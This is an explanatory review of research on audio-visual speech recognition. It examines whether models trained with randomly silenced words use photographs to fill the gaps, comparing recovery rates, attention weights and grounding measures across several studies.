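# Do models trained with random masking use a second input channel when the first is missing?

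## The question, the models and the measures

In multimodal speech recognition, a model transcribes speech using an image or a video along with the audio. The audio is the *primary signal*, the input that is normally enough for the task. The image or video is a *backup channel*, a second input that could supply what the primary signal lacks. Researchers have tried to teach models to use the backup channel by hiding parts of the audio during training, and have then looked for evidence that the models learned to do so.

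*Looking Enhances Listening* (Srinivasan, Sanabria and Metze, 2020) gives a typical case. A speaker reads out a photograph's caption, "A dog wearing a collar jumping from a platform". The researchers replace the word "dog" with silence and give the model the damaged recording and the photograph. The model writes "dog", while an *audio-only model*, the same recognizer trained and tested without images, writes "woman".

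The word "dog" may have come from the photograph or from the *language prior*, which is what a model can predict from word statistics and the surrounding words. Something that wears a collar and jumps is probably a dog. The audio-only model filled in "woman" instead, which is some evidence that "dog" was not a guess from the language prior alone. But one caption proves little, and across the same experiments the audio-only model filled in roughly 45% of the silenced words correctly.

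By 2019, researchers had good reasons to suspect that models given images were not using them. Elliott (2018), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Translation*, gave three translation systems the wrong images and found that only one was sensitive to the change. In speech, Caglayan, Sanabria and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Grounding for Sequence-to-Sequence Speech Recognition*, cut a recognizer's error rate from 19.4% to about 18.0% by training it with visual features from instructional videos. When they then removed the layer that fed in those features, the error rate stayed at about 18.0%. One explanation is that the extra input acted as *regularization*, reducing overfitting during training even if its content was never useful.

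Srinivasan, Sanabria and Metze (2019) tested this more directly in *Analyzing Utility of Visual Context in Multimodal Speech Recognition Under Noisy Conditions*. Their four models with images all beat the audio-only model on intact speech, by 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points. The researchers then silenced color words in the test recordings, reasoning that a model given a photograph of a man in red shorts should be able to supply "red". None of the four got a silenced color right where the audio-only model got it wrong. However, all four had been trained on undamaged audio, so training had rarely required them to use the image.

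Caglayan, Madhyastha and colleagues (2019), in *Probing the Need for Visual Context in Multimodal Machine Translation*, had already reached a similar conclusion about translation. They blamed the standard dataset, whose sentences are so short, simple and repetitive that the image adds nothing to the source text. When they withheld part of the text, their models did use the image to translate better. The speech researchers adopted this idea and began to corrupt the training data as well as the test data.

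The question is still open in translation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Images Needed in Multimodal Machine Translation?*, sort sentences by whether a translator needs the image. A translator needs it for "He is holding a bat", where "bat" is ambiguous, but not for "He sat on the bank of the river", where the rest of the sentence makes the meaning of "bank" clear. Only 1,242 of their 3,053 sentences needed the image, even though most of the collection came from datasets built around ambiguity.

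### From sound to words

The central case is *Multimodal Speech Recognition with Unstructured Audio Masking* (Srinivasan, Metze and colleagues, 2020), which trained recognizers on audio with randomly silenced words and concluded that the models were "right for the right reasons". The recognizer consists of an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that produces the transcript one word at a time.

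Software first cuts the recording into overlapping 25-millisecond windows and describes each with 43 numbers, 40 for the energy in different frequency bands and 3 for pitch. The encoder processes this sequence forwards and backwards with six recurrent layers, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The middle two layers each skip every other step, which shortens the sequence to a quarter of its length. The encoder outputs a list of vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$, each describing a short stretch of speech and taking into account what comes before and after it.

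The decoder has two recurrent layers. At output word $t$ the lower layer combines the word just written with its memory of the earlier ones and produces a state $s_t$. The decoder now needs the part of the recording that matters for the next word, and it gets this by *attention*, which is a weighted average. A small network gives every stretch of speech a score, the scores become positive weights that sum to 1, and the weights determine how much each stretch contributes:

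$$e_{tj} = a^\top \tanh(W s_t + U h_j), \qquad \alpha_{tj} = \frac{\exp(e_{tj})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{tk})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_j \alpha_{tj} h_j$$

The model learns $a$, $W$ and $U$ during training. If the next word is "collar", a well-trained model puts most of the weight on the moment when the speaker said "collar", so $z_t$ summarizes that moment. The upper decoder layer takes in $z_t$, and the model uses the layer's output to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Since $s_t$ carries the words already written, the decoder also works as a language model and holds the language prior.

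### Splitting the weight between audio and image

A ResNet-50, an image-recognition network already trained to classify photographs by object, turns the image into 2,048 numbers, and a learned linear layer reduces these to a single vector $v$ of 256 numbers. This vector describes the whole image and stays the same for every word of the caption.

To combine $v$ with the audio, the 2020 model borrows a *hierarchical attention* layer from Libovický and Helcl (2017), in *Attention Strategies for Multi-Source Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*. This is a second round of attention on top of the one just described, and it has only two things to average, the audio summary $z_t$ and the image vector $v$. Each gets a score that depends on the decoder's current state:

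$$e_a = b^\top \tanh(W' s_t + U_a z_t), \qquad e_v = b^\top \tanh(W' s_t + U_v v)$$

$$\alpha_v = \frac{\exp(e_v)}{\exp(e_a) + \exp(e_v)}, \qquad \alpha_a = 1 - \alpha_v, \qquad z_t^{\text{hier}} = \alpha_a z_t + \alpha_v v$$

The upper decoder layer then receives $z_t^{\text{hier}}$ in place of $z_t$. The number $\alpha_v$ is the *visual attention weight*, the share between 0 and 1 that the layer gives to the image when the model produces a word. (Libovický and Helcl also multiply each vector by a learned matrix before averaging. Imperial College London's *Module pysimt.layers.attention.hierarchical*, a published implementation of such a layer, averages the vectors directly, as the formula here does.)

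As an invented example, let the vectors have two entries instead of 256, with $z_t = (4, 0)$ and $v = (0, 2)$. At a clearly spoken word the scores might be $e_a = 2.2$ and $e_v = 0$. The weights are then 0.9 for the audio and 0.1 for the image, and the decoder receives $(3.6, 0.2)$, which is nearly all audio. At a silenced word the scores might be $e_a = 0$ and $e_v = 1.1$. The image then has a weight of 0.75, and with the same two vectors the decoder receives $(1.0, 1.5)$.

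*Fine-Grained Grounding for Multimodal Speech Recognition* (Srinivasan, Metze and colleagues, 2020), a sister paper by the same four researchers, describes this pattern as the expected one. The audio weight should be high when the speech is clean, and the visual weight should rise when the speech is missing, provided the model uses the image effectively. The training data has no labels for where the weight should go, so the model learns the split as a by-product of training to produce correct transcripts.

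The random-masking study also tested four other ways to feed in the image. The first adds a version of the image vector to every slice of audio before the encoder. The second attaches it to the previous word as input to the decoder, and the third does the same but scales the vector by a number between 0 and 1. The fourth joins it to $z_t$ without any weighting. The hierarchical model is the only one that divides a fixed total of attention weight between audio and image, so the evidence from attention weights comes from that model.

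### The spoken captions

The data come from the Flickr 8K Audio Caption Corpus, which contains 40,000 spoken captions of 8,000 natural images (MIT CSAIL, *The Flickr Audio Caption Corpus*). Harwath and Glass (2015), in *Deep Multimodal Semantic Embeddings for Speech and Images*, started from an existing collection of photographs of people and animals doing things, each captioned by five different writers. They paid 183 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, half a cent per caption to read the captions aloud. The recordings total 65 hours and are divided into 30,000 captions for training, 5,000 for development and 5,000 for testing.

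The workers who recorded this corpus read prepared captions aloud, and the collection software accepted a recording only if Google's speech recognizer recovered at least 60% of the caption's words. The intact audio is therefore nearly always sufficient, and a model gains little from the picture unless part of the sound is missing. The captions are also formulaic, which strengthens the language prior, so a model trained on thousands of sentences about dogs and men in shirts can fill many gaps without the picture.

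### Random word masking

In *random word masking*, the researchers replace the audio of randomly chosen words with silence during both training and testing.

1. An older type of speech recognizer takes each recording together with its correct transcript and marks where every word starts and ends.
2. Because these marks can be slightly off, the researchers move both outwards by 25% of the word's duration. A word that lasts from 1.0 to 1.4 seconds gets a segment from 0.9 to 1.5.
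3. They cut out the segment and put exactly 0.5 seconds of silence in its place, however long the word was. With silences of varying length, the model could tell a long word from a short one by the gap.
4. They make four copies of each recording, in which every word has a 0%, 20%, 40% or 60% chance of being silenced. The transcript and the photograph stay intact.

The 40,000 captions thus become 160,000, with about 30% of the words missing on average. The model trains on everything from clean speech to recordings with more than half the words missing. The researchers also ran a version with white noise in place of silence.

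Earlier in 2020, *Looking Enhances Listening* had used *entity masking*, which silences only a fixed set of words for things that can be seen. The set was either the 100 most frequent nouns, about 17.5% of all words in the corpus, or a list of places, about 5.4%. The researchers said they moved to random words because real noise can affect any word. Srinivasan and colleagues also noticed a second drawback of entity masking in their own results: the decoder learns that a silence always stands for a word from the set, so it only has to choose from a known list. Random masking removes the list, but a clean half-second of silence still clearly shows that a word is missing, and few real disturbances are that clean.

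### Word error rate and recovery rate

The usual measure of a speech recognizer is the *word error rate*. Software lines up the model's transcript with the correct one and counts the wrong words $S$, the missing words $D$ and the added words $I$. With $N$ words in the correct transcript,

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

For the caption about the dog, the audio-only model wrote "A woman wearing a collar jumping into a hurdle". Three of the nine words are wrong, an error rate of 33%. A model with the image wrote "A dog wearing a collar jumping through a puddle", which has two errors, or 22%.

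The trouble with this number is that it covers every word, including those the model could hear perfectly well. If training with images makes a recognizer slightly better at prepositions, the error rate falls and the photograph has contributed nothing to the gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore introduced the *recovery rate*, the share of masked words that the model transcribes correctly:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{masked words transcribed correctly}}{\text{all masked words}}$$

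If "dog" and "platform" were the two masked words in the caption, the audio-only model would have a recovery rate of zero and the model with the image would have a rate of 50%. In the random-masking study, the design with the lowest word error rate did not have the highest recovery rate. The recovery rate is strict. In one of that study's examples, the model wrote "child" for a masked "toddler", which counts as a failure even though "child" fairly describes the photograph.

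The recovery rate measures how often the model fills a gap correctly, including by lucky guesses. It doesn't show where the model got the word, so the researchers needed further evidence to explain the results.

### What "right for the right reasons" requires

The phrase "right for the right reasons" had a definition in machine learning before the speech papers used it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) calls a model accurate if most of its predictions are correct, and applies the phrase only if what the model has learned also holds up on new data and agrees with what experts know about the problem.

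One of their experiments shows the difference. They added a gray patch to a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the patch indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that scored 96% on the ordinary test images scored 99.6% on the patched training images and 55% on the patched test images, because it had learned to rely on the patch.

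Both of the later 2020 speech papers say that their models are right for the right reasons, but neither cites Ross and colleagues or gives its own definition. The 2017 standard is fairly demanding when applied to masked speech. A person who misses a word and looks at the photograph will say "dog" because it shows a dog, and would say "horse" if it showed a horse. This can only work for a *groundable word*, one whose meaning can be seen in the image, such as "dog" or "red", so a photograph is little help with an adverb.

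The evidence for the speech models bears on three claims. The weakest is that the model *attends* to the image, meaning that the visual attention weight is high, or rises, when the model fills a gap. The weight might rise simply because the audio summary of a silence contains no useful information, while the model predicts the word from its language prior. Libovický and Helcl's own translation system is a reason for caution. In an example they plotted, the weight on the image rose at the content words, yet their best model with images scored 32.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while the text-only model scored 33.0.

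A stronger claim is that the model's *output depends* on the image, so that changing or removing the image changes the transcript. In the hierarchical model, the image reaches the decoder only through the attention layer, so the output can depend on the image only if that layer gives it some weight. Weight on the image does not prove that the output depends on it, however, because the decoder can receive the image vector and barely use it. Testing the claim requires changing the image and comparing the transcripts.

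The strongest of the three claims is that the output depends on the *relevant content* of the image. A model's transcript could change whenever the picture changes without this being true. An unfamiliar or mismatched image might disrupt the decoder in general. Or the model might take only the broad type of scene from the image, such as grass in daylight, and write the noun that most often goes with it, which in this corpus is often "dog". The claim holds if the dog in the picture leads the model to write "dog", and a horse in the same field would have led it to write "horse". Only this claim meets the standard that Ross and colleagues set.

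## Comparison with audio-only models

One way to test whether images help is to silence the same words for a model with images and an audio-only model, then count how many each recovers. The 2019 study with silenced color words had a negative result on this test. Srinivasan and colleagues trained their models on about 400,000 free-form spoken descriptions of scenes from the PlacesAudio collection and silenced words only in the 500 test recordings. On intact speech, their best model with images beat the audio-only model by 4.2 percentage points. This gain fell to 3.5 points when they silenced the color words and to 2.9 when they silenced a random selection of nouns. When they silenced the last two to ten words of each recording, the gain generally shrank as the silence grew longer.

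About 275 color words were silenced in the test recordings, and the images did not help restore any of them. If the images had been filling gaps, the gain from using them should have grown with the number of gaps. Silencing the color words, which made up 2.88% of the test words, raised the audio-only model's error rate by 2.8 points, roughly what one would expect if it missed every one. The error rate of the best model with images rose by 3.5 points, so the silences must have caused some errors beyond the silenced words themselves.

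### Translation with hidden words

Caglayan and colleagues, who hid words during both training and testing, got a positive result in translation. They took 30,000 English photo captions with French translations and replaced certain English words with a placeholder. They scored the output with METEOR, which compares the words of a translation with those of a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. METEOR gives credit for shared stems and paraphrases as well as exact matches, penalizes missing words more than extra ones, and deducts points for differences in word order.

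On intact captions, the text-only model scored 70.6 and the best models with images scored 70.9, which is not a statistically significant difference. With the color words hidden, the scores were 68.4 and 69.0, a significant difference. The gap is small because colors are only about 3% of the words. On the 247 test sentences that had lost a color, the gain was 1.6 points, and the share of colors translated correctly rose from 32.5% to 44.5% in the models that attend to the image. In one example, the text-only model translated a towel's hidden color as white, while the model with the image correctly translated it as blue.

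Hiding the nouns for visible things had a larger effect, since these nouns are 26.2% of the words. With them hidden, the image raised scores by up to 4.2 METEOR points in French, 2.7 in German and 1.7 in Czech. But the text-only model's French score had dropped from 75.9 to 50.5, so the image recovered only about a sixth of the loss.

These gains are the most carefully tested of their kind, because Caglayan and colleagues trained every system three times from different random starting points, reported the spread and checked the differences for significance. But a placeholder, like a clean silence in speech, signals that something is missing. *Impact of Visual Context on Noisy Multimodal NMT* (2023) points out that this pushes the model to search the image.

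### Silenced nouns and places

In *Looking Enhances Listening*, Srinivasan and colleagues applied the method to speech. They used entity masking in training and testing, and compared two networks for describing the photograph, one trained to recognize objects and the other trained to recognize 365 kinds of place.

| Silenced words | Audio-only recovery rate | With object features | With place features |
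|---|---|---|---|
| 100 most frequent nouns | 46.0% | 57.8% | 52.6% |
| Places | 42.7% | 57.0% | 53.7% |

The images added 12 to 14 points with object features, and the gains were similar when white noise replaced the silence. Object features worked better than place features, even for place words. The researchers suspected that the photographs in this corpus differ too much from those used to train the place network.

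Given a list of yes-or-no entries marking which words had been masked, the model recovered about 93% of them, which is an estimate of how high the recovery rate could go. So the decoder could put nearly every missing noun in its place if it knew which nouns were missing. With a photograph instead of the list, it recovered less than 60%, so either the image features lack much of the needed information or the decoder fails to extract it.

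### The floor set by the language prior

The audio-only recognizer still recovered about 45% of the silenced words. Srinivasan and colleagues suspected that the captions were predictable. To check, they trained a separate language model and had it predict each masked word from the correct words before it. It predicted the right word 34% of the time. Under entity masking, though, the recognizer only has to choose from the masked set. When the researchers counted only the language model's predictions that belonged to that set, its accuracy rose to 45%, the same as the audio-only recognizer's.

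The match is probably partly luck. The check dropped cases where the language model guessed outside the set, instead of making it choose from the set. The language model also received only the words before the gap, while the recognizer also receives the audio after it. Still, the check makes it plausible that the language prior explains most of the 45%.

Larger language models can infer more from context. In *Read My Lips*, Razlighi, Ning and colleagues (2026) restored silenced stretches of one, three or five words in videos where the speaker's mouth is hard or impossible to see. A lip reader alone recovered 8.6% of these stretches exactly. Adding a 12-billion-parameter language model, which received the lip reader's guesses and a transcript of the surrounding speech, raised this to 22.4%. Because the lips were nearly unreadable, most of the increase presumably came from context.

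The floor matters for how to read a gain. Of every 100 silenced nouns, the model with images recovered about 58, and a model without pictures could recover 46. The difference of 11.8 points is also a net figure. Let $G$ be the share of masked words that only the model with images gets right, and $L$ the share that only the audio-only model gets right. Then

$$\text{recovery rate with images} - \text{audio-only recovery rate} = G - L$$

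One of the study's examples contains both kinds of word. It is a caption about a boy in red shorts holding a basketball on a basketball court. The audio-only model wrote "boy" correctly but replaced the basketball with a soccer ball. The models with images got the basketball and the court right but changed the boy to a man.

So the model with images must have recovered at least 11.8% of the masked nouns in cases where the audio-only model failed. This is a real net benefit, but the comparison only counts correct words, so it doesn't show which ones the model recovered using the images. It also doesn't show whether the benefit came from the content of the photographs. The extra input might have acted as regularization and made the model better at guessing. Training on mismatched images tests that possibility more directly, but the pattern of gains under random masking also provides relevant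 evidence.

### Recovery under random masking

Srinivasan and colleagues found lower recovery rates and smaller gains under random word masking, where the masked words don't come from a short list. The table compares the audio-only model with the hierarchical attention model and the variant that adds the image to the audio before the encoder.

| Chance of masking each word | Recovery: audio-only | Recovery: image at encoder | Recovery: hierarchical | Word error: audio-only | Word error: hierarchical |
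|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | – | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 36.5% | 36.5% | 40.3% | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| 40% | 30.9% | 31.3% | 35.2% | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| 60% | 24.7% | 25.1% | 30.1% | 57.1% | 54.7% |
| All levels together | 29.3% | 29.3% | 33.5% | 34.0% | 33.2% |

The hierarchical model's advantage in recovering masked words grows from 3.8 points at 20% masking to 5.4 points at 60%, a pattern that was absent in 2019. The advantage probably grows because each additional silenced word leaves fewer words to guess from, while the photograph stays intact. The three other variants that feed the image into the decoder recovered between 32.0% and 33.0% of the masked words overall. One of them, which scales the image vector before attaching it to the previous word, had the lowest overall word error rate, at 32.6%.

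The encoder variant received the same photographs and masked training as the other variants, but it filled hardly any more gaps than the audio-only model. It therefore works as an accidental control, showing that adding an image input is not enough by itself to raise the recovery rate. This counts somewhat against regularization as the explanation for the other variants' gains. However, the encoder variant did improve when the researchers trained and tested it on clean speech, as one would expect if regularization were at work there.

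### Word types and training schemes

Srinivasan and colleagues then silenced one type of word at a time in the test recordings. They tested the audio-only model and three versions of the hierarchical model that differed only in the masking used in training. The table gives the recovery rates.

| Silenced words | Audio-only, random masking | With image, random masking | With image, entity masking | With image, no masking |
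|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 37.2% | 47.9% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
| Places | 28.0% | 40.0% | 43.1% | 2.4% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% | 29.7% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Colors | 26.6% | 30.4% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Verbs | 26.0% | 27.9% | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Adverbs | 30.4% | 29.2% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| Numbers | 56.7% | 58.1% | 4.3% | 3.5% |

Under random masking, the image helps most with nouns and places, by 10.7 and 12.0 points. It adds just under 4 points for adjectives and colors, about 2 for verbs, and nothing for adverbs. This pattern is consistent with the model using the image, since there is no obvious reason why regularization would help more with nouns than with adverbs. But a model that used the image only to identify the broad type of scene would show much the same pattern.

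A model can get many number words right using only the language prior. About 60% of the number words in these captions are "two", so a model that always wrote "two" would do about as well as either model in the table.

The training scheme has a much larger effect than the image. Without masking in training, the model recovered 4.3% of silenced nouns and even less of everything else. Entity masking raised this to 59.1% for nouns but left adjectives at 4.7%, because the model had learned to fill every silence with a noun. Random masking recovered fewer nouns (47.9%) but more adjectives (29.7%). The researchers took this as support for random masking, and it is clearly better for training a recognizer to handle unpredictable gaps.

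The audio-only model with random masking also recovers 26.0% of adjectives. Most of the rise from 0.7% to 29.7% therefore does not require an image, which accounts for the remaining 3.7 points. The model mainly learns to write a plausible word where the audio is missing.

The same figures show that a model trained without silences fails even on words that the language prior alone could supply. The 2019 model's failure to fill in colors is therefore weak evidence that it can't detect them in the visual input, since it may not have learned to fill gaps at all.

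### Describing objects separately

The small gain on colors is odd, because colors are easy to see in a photograph. This may be because a single vector for the whole image blurs together the red shorts and the green grass. In *Fine-Grained Grounding for Multimodal Speech Recognition*, Srinivasan and colleagues replaced the single vector with 36. An object detector marks 36 rectangles that are likely to contain an object, and a network turns each into a vector. At every output word, an attention layer averages these vectors, with more weight on the rectangles it scores as relevant, and the hierarchical layer then weighs the result against the audio. They again trained with random word masking.

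| Silenced words | Audio-only | Whole image | Object regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 37.6% | 48.2% | 52.4% |
| Places | 29.3% | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| Adjectives | 27.4% | 30.1% | 38.0% |
| Colors | 27.2% | 29.9% | 46.0% |
| Verbs | 27.6% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Adverbs | 28.4% | 30.6% | 26.7% |
| Numbers | 56.1% | 56.7% | 57.4% |

The increase for colors, from 27.2% to 46.0%, is probably the best behavioral evidence that a speech model uses what is in the picture. A model that recognized only the general type of scene, such as a street or a beach, should not gain this much, because the type of scene is little help in predicting whether a shirt is red or blue.

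Size can't explain the advantage over the whole-image model either, because both models have 9.1 million parameters. (The audio-only model has 8.3 million.) It is less clear that the gain comes from looking at the right part of the image. The detector's network is deeper than the whole-image model's and was trained on different photographs, so part of the gain may come from richer descriptions.

On clean speech, the object regions made little difference. The model that used them had a word error rate of 14.1%, compared with 13.6% for the audio-only model. The share of words transcribed correctly differed between the two models by at most 1.3 percentage points for any word type. For nouns, it was 96.1% with object regions and 96.0% with audio only. The researchers noted that captions read aloud are easy to transcribe, and expected that images might help with accents or less tidy speech.

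Neither of the two random-masking studies reports repeated training runs. Among the masked-speech experiments described here, only *Looking Enhances Listening* does, and it gives the average of three runs without a spread. The two random-masking studies partly repeat each other, because both compare an audio-only model with a hierarchical model that sees the whole image. On nouns, the model with the image does 10.7 points better in one study and 10.6 in the other. On adverbs, it does 1.2 points worse in one and 2.2 points better in the other. The studies seem to have tested word types on different portions of the corpus, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the noise. It suggests that the gains on nouns and places are reliable and that differences of two or three points on verbs, adverbs and numbers mean very little.

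### Spoken household instructions

Photo captions are a favorable case because the speaker describes exactly what is in the picture. *Multimodal Speech Recognition for Language-Guided Embodied Agents* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested instructions to a simulated household robot. The image shows what the robot sees after finishing the previous step. If noise covers the last word of "Put the egg in the microwave", an audio-only model may guess "fridge", while a model that sees a microwave on the counter can make a better guess.

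They generated the speech by computer from written instructions, about 41,000 of them for training, and replaced words with noise in training and testing. Their recognizer used a speech encoder and an image encoder that had each trained on large collections beforehand. They tested it in rooms that had appeared in training and in new ones. These are the recovery rates for a single synthetic voice:

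| Masking | Familiar rooms: audio-only | Familiar rooms: with image | New rooms: audio-only | New rooms: with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of frequent nouns | 61.1% | 64.3% | 60.6% | 62.2% |
| 40% of frequent nouns | 56.1% | 60.5% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| All frequent nouns | 48.0% | 56.8% | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| 20% of all words | 51.4% | 57.7% | 52.0% | 53.4% |
| 40% of all words | 38.8% | 45.9% | 37.5% | 40.4% |

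The headline result is that the models with images recovered up to 30% more masked words, in relative terms, than the audio-only models. In absolute terms, the largest gain in the table is 8.8 points, which is 18% more words than the audio-only model recovered. As in the caption studies, the gains grow with the amount of masking and come almost entirely from nouns. With 40% of all words masked in familiar rooms, the model with images recovered 31% more nouns than the audio-only model and 0.1% fewer other words.

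With all frequent nouns masked, the gain falls from 8.8 points in rooms the model has seen before to 3.6 in new rooms, so more than half of it depended on having seen the room. A model that recognizes a kitchen can predict the words that usually went with it without identifying the object the speaker means. The 3.6-point gain is better evidence that the model identifies objects in the image. Chang and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the smaller gains in new rooms are.

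A separately trained robot agent also received the transcripts as instructions. In familiar rooms, it completed more tasks with transcripts from the model with images than with those from the audio-only model, and the difference grew as more nouns were masked. The agent did best with the original written instructions.

### Stronger recognizers and intact speech

The 2020 models were weak recognizers by later standards, and images help a better recognizer less. In *Improving Multimodal Speech Recognition by Data Augmentation and Speech Representations*, Oneață and Cucu (2022) started from a recognizer already trained on a large collection of audiobooks. On the same spoken captions, without masking at test time, their audio-only model had a word error rate of 3.8%. Their models with images did slightly worse, at 4.3% and 4.7%.

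Images did help a little on two other collections. The error rate fell from 11.8% to between 10.8% and 11.1% on instructional videos, and from 4.3% to about 4% on spoken descriptions of photographs. But Oneață and Cucu had trained the models that used images on speech with random stretches of time and frequency blanked out, and the audio-only models in this comparison on undamaged speech. When they trained the audio-only model on speech masked in the same way, its error rate on the instructional videos was 11.2%, which reduces the gain from images there to between 0.1 and 0.4 points. They also found that the audio-only model's most frequent errors on these videos involved short words such as "and" and "the", which no image can supply. They concluded that it was still unclear how their system used the image.

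Visual context is more useful when speech is ambiguous, even if no audio is masked. *Seeing the Context* (Tian, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested the same general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with and without video on Mandarin, in which many words sound alike. On the researchers' own test set, which they selected for ambiguous speech suited to visual context, video cut the share of wrong characters from 19.25% to 12.21%. On recorded presentations with slides, it raised the share from 11.71% to 22.45%. Tian and colleagues found that such models often copy on-screen text even when it conflicts with the audio. Because the effect of video depended on the recordings, a comparison on one collection is a poor guide to another.

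## Attention weights at masked words

A recovery rate doesn't show where a correct word came from, so Srinivasan and colleagues looked at how the hierarchical model divided its attention between audio and image as it wrote each word. They counted how often the image received a high weight when the model filled a gap, and plotted how the weight changed from word to word. They concluded that models trained with random word masking "attend to the visual signal when the audio signal is unavailable". In their companion paper on object regions, they checked which part of the photograph the model attended to.

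### Two definitions of grounding rate

The count is the *grounding rate*. Among the masked words that the model recovered correctly, it is the share for which the visual attention weight $\alpha_v$ exceeded a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{grounding rate} = \frac{\text{correctly recovered masked words with } \alpha_v > \tau}{\text{correctly recovered masked words}}$$

The two papers set the threshold $\tau$ differently. In the random-masking study, $\tau$ is 0.5. The weights for audio and image sum to 1, so a word counts as grounded if the image received more weight than the audio. In *Fine-Grained Grounding*, Srinivasan and colleagues set $\tau$ to the model's average visual weight over all the words it wrote for the development recordings, at all four levels of masking. A word counts as grounded if the image received more weight than this average.

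The two definitions can classify the same word differently. Suppose the visual weight averages 0.1 at intact words and 0.8 at silenced ones. With 30% of the words silenced, the overall average is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. A recovered word with a visual weight of 0.35 is then grounded by the second definition but not by the first. At that word, the audio had almost twice as much weight as the image. The second threshold also depends on the recordings, because silencing more words raises the overall average. Neither paper gives that average.

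The first column of rates below comes from the random-masking study and the other two from *Fine-Grained Grounding*.

| Silenced words | Whole image, threshold 0.5 | Whole image, average as threshold | Object regions, average as threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 92.7% | 88.1% | 91.5% |
| Places | 92.5% | 88.1% | 91.8% |
| Adjectives | 76.8% | 68.5% | 87.0% |
| Colors | 75.5% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
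| Verbs | 67.6% | 50.2% | 58.7% |
| Adverbs | 33.5% | 25.5% | 28.5% |
| Numbers | 82.3% | 90.9% | 87.9% |

(In the text of the random-masking study, the researchers put verbs at about 76%, along with adjectives. Their table has 67.6%.)

The two whole-image columns describe the same design, trained separately for each paper. Rates in the second column are lower than in the first for six of the seven word types, although one would expect them to be higher. Most words in the development recordings are intact, so the average visual weight should be below 0.5, and for a single trained model a lower threshold can only raise the grounding rate. Perhaps the average was above 0.5, which would mean that the model gave the image more weight than the audio even though most of the words were audible. Or the two trained models may split their attention quite differently, in which case the exact rates are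 weak evidence about the design. The papers also seem to have used different portions of the corpus, which may account for some of the difference. The ranking of word types is more stable than the rates, with nouns and places near the top and adverbs at the bottom in all three columns.

### The weight before and after a gap

For each word type, Srinivasan and colleagues also averaged the visual weight at the masked word, the two words before it and the two words after it. The more easily a photograph can show what a type of word refers to, the more weight the image received at the masked word. In the captions they plotted individually, the visual weight was much higher at the silenced words than at the other words.

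This pattern rules out the explanation that grounding rates are high simply because the models weight the image heavily at every word. A model that gave the image a weight of 0.6 at every word would have a grounding rate of 100% by the first definition, even though it didn't respond to gaps.

The differences between word types are more informative than the rise itself. Every gap is the same half-second of silence, so the silence doesn't indicate whether a noun or an adverb is missing. The attention layer can only infer this from the surrounding speech and the words already written. After "a man in red", for example, the next word is probably something he is wearing. The layer has evidently learned to give the image more weight when the next word is likely to name something visible. It is unlikely to have learned this if the image had been useless in training.

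However, the layer computes the weight before the model outputs the word. The weight can reflect the kind of word the decoder is predicting, but it doesn't show whether the image then determined the choice between "dog" and "horse".

Because the audio and visual weights sum to 1, the visual weight rises when the audio's score falls, even if the image's score stays the same. For example, if the image's score stays at 0 while the audio's score falls from 2.2 to −1.1, the visual weight rises from 0.1 to 0.75.

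More recent work on lip-reading has the same ambiguity. In *Cross-Modal Bottleneck Fusion For Noise Robust Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (2026), Ok, Choi and colleagues built a recognizer whose audio and video streams exchange information only through a small set of learned vectors. They estimated how much each input contributes to the audio stream using attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of successive layers. The video's share of the total contribution from video and audio rose as they added noise, which they interpret as greater reliance on the video. This share would also rise if the noise only reduced the audio's contribution.

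### Grounding rate and recovery gain

If the image supplied most of the words that count as grounded, a high grounding rate should come with a large gain over the audio-only model. The next table compares the grounding rate with the gain, using results from the random-masking study. The gain is the recovery rate with images minus the audio-only recovery rate, which for nouns is 47.9 − 37.2 = 10.7 points. The last column divides the gain by the recovery rate with images. For nouns, this is 10.7 / 47.9, or about 22% of the recovered nouns.

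| Silenced words | Grounding rate | Recovery gain (points) | Gain as a share of recovered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 92.7% | 10.7 | 22.3% |
| Places | 92.5% | 12.0 | 30.0% |
| Adjectives | 76.8% | 3.7 | 12.5% |
| Colors | 75.5% | 3.8 | 12.5% |
| Verbs | 67.6% | 1.9 | 6.8% |
| Adverbs | 33.5% | −1.2 | −4.1% |
| Numbers | 82.3% | 1.4 | 2.4% |

Out of 1,000 silenced nouns, the model with images recovers 479, and it gives the image more than half the weight for 444 of these. The audio-only model recovers 372, so the net gain is 107 nouns. Out of 1,000 silenced numbers, the model with images recovers 581, of which 478 count as grounded, but the net gain over the audio-only model is 14.

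The gain is a net difference between two separately trained models, so it does not measure how many words one of them used the image to predict. The gap between 444 and 107 therefore does not mean that the model guessed the other 337 nouns.

Moreover, when both models write "dog", one may have taken the word from the photograph and the other from the language prior. This could happen often, because Srinivasan and colleagues found in *Looking Enhances Listening* that a language model could predict many of the masked words from the preceding text. The model may therefore use the image for many words it could have guessed, and the comparison can't show how many.

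The results for numbers are harder to reconcile with the researchers' reading of the measure. The image received most of the weight for 82.3% of the recovered numbers, yet the gain of 1.4 points is small enough to be noise. The object-region model has the same mismatch, with a grounding rate of 87.9% and a gain of 1.3 points. In *Fine-Grained Grounding*, Srinivasan and colleagues concluded that the model uses the image for numbers, but to limited effect. They suggested that objects are hard to count in cluttered pictures, and that the model had learned to favor "two", the most common number in the captions. They went on to test the first explanation with captions about three dogs.

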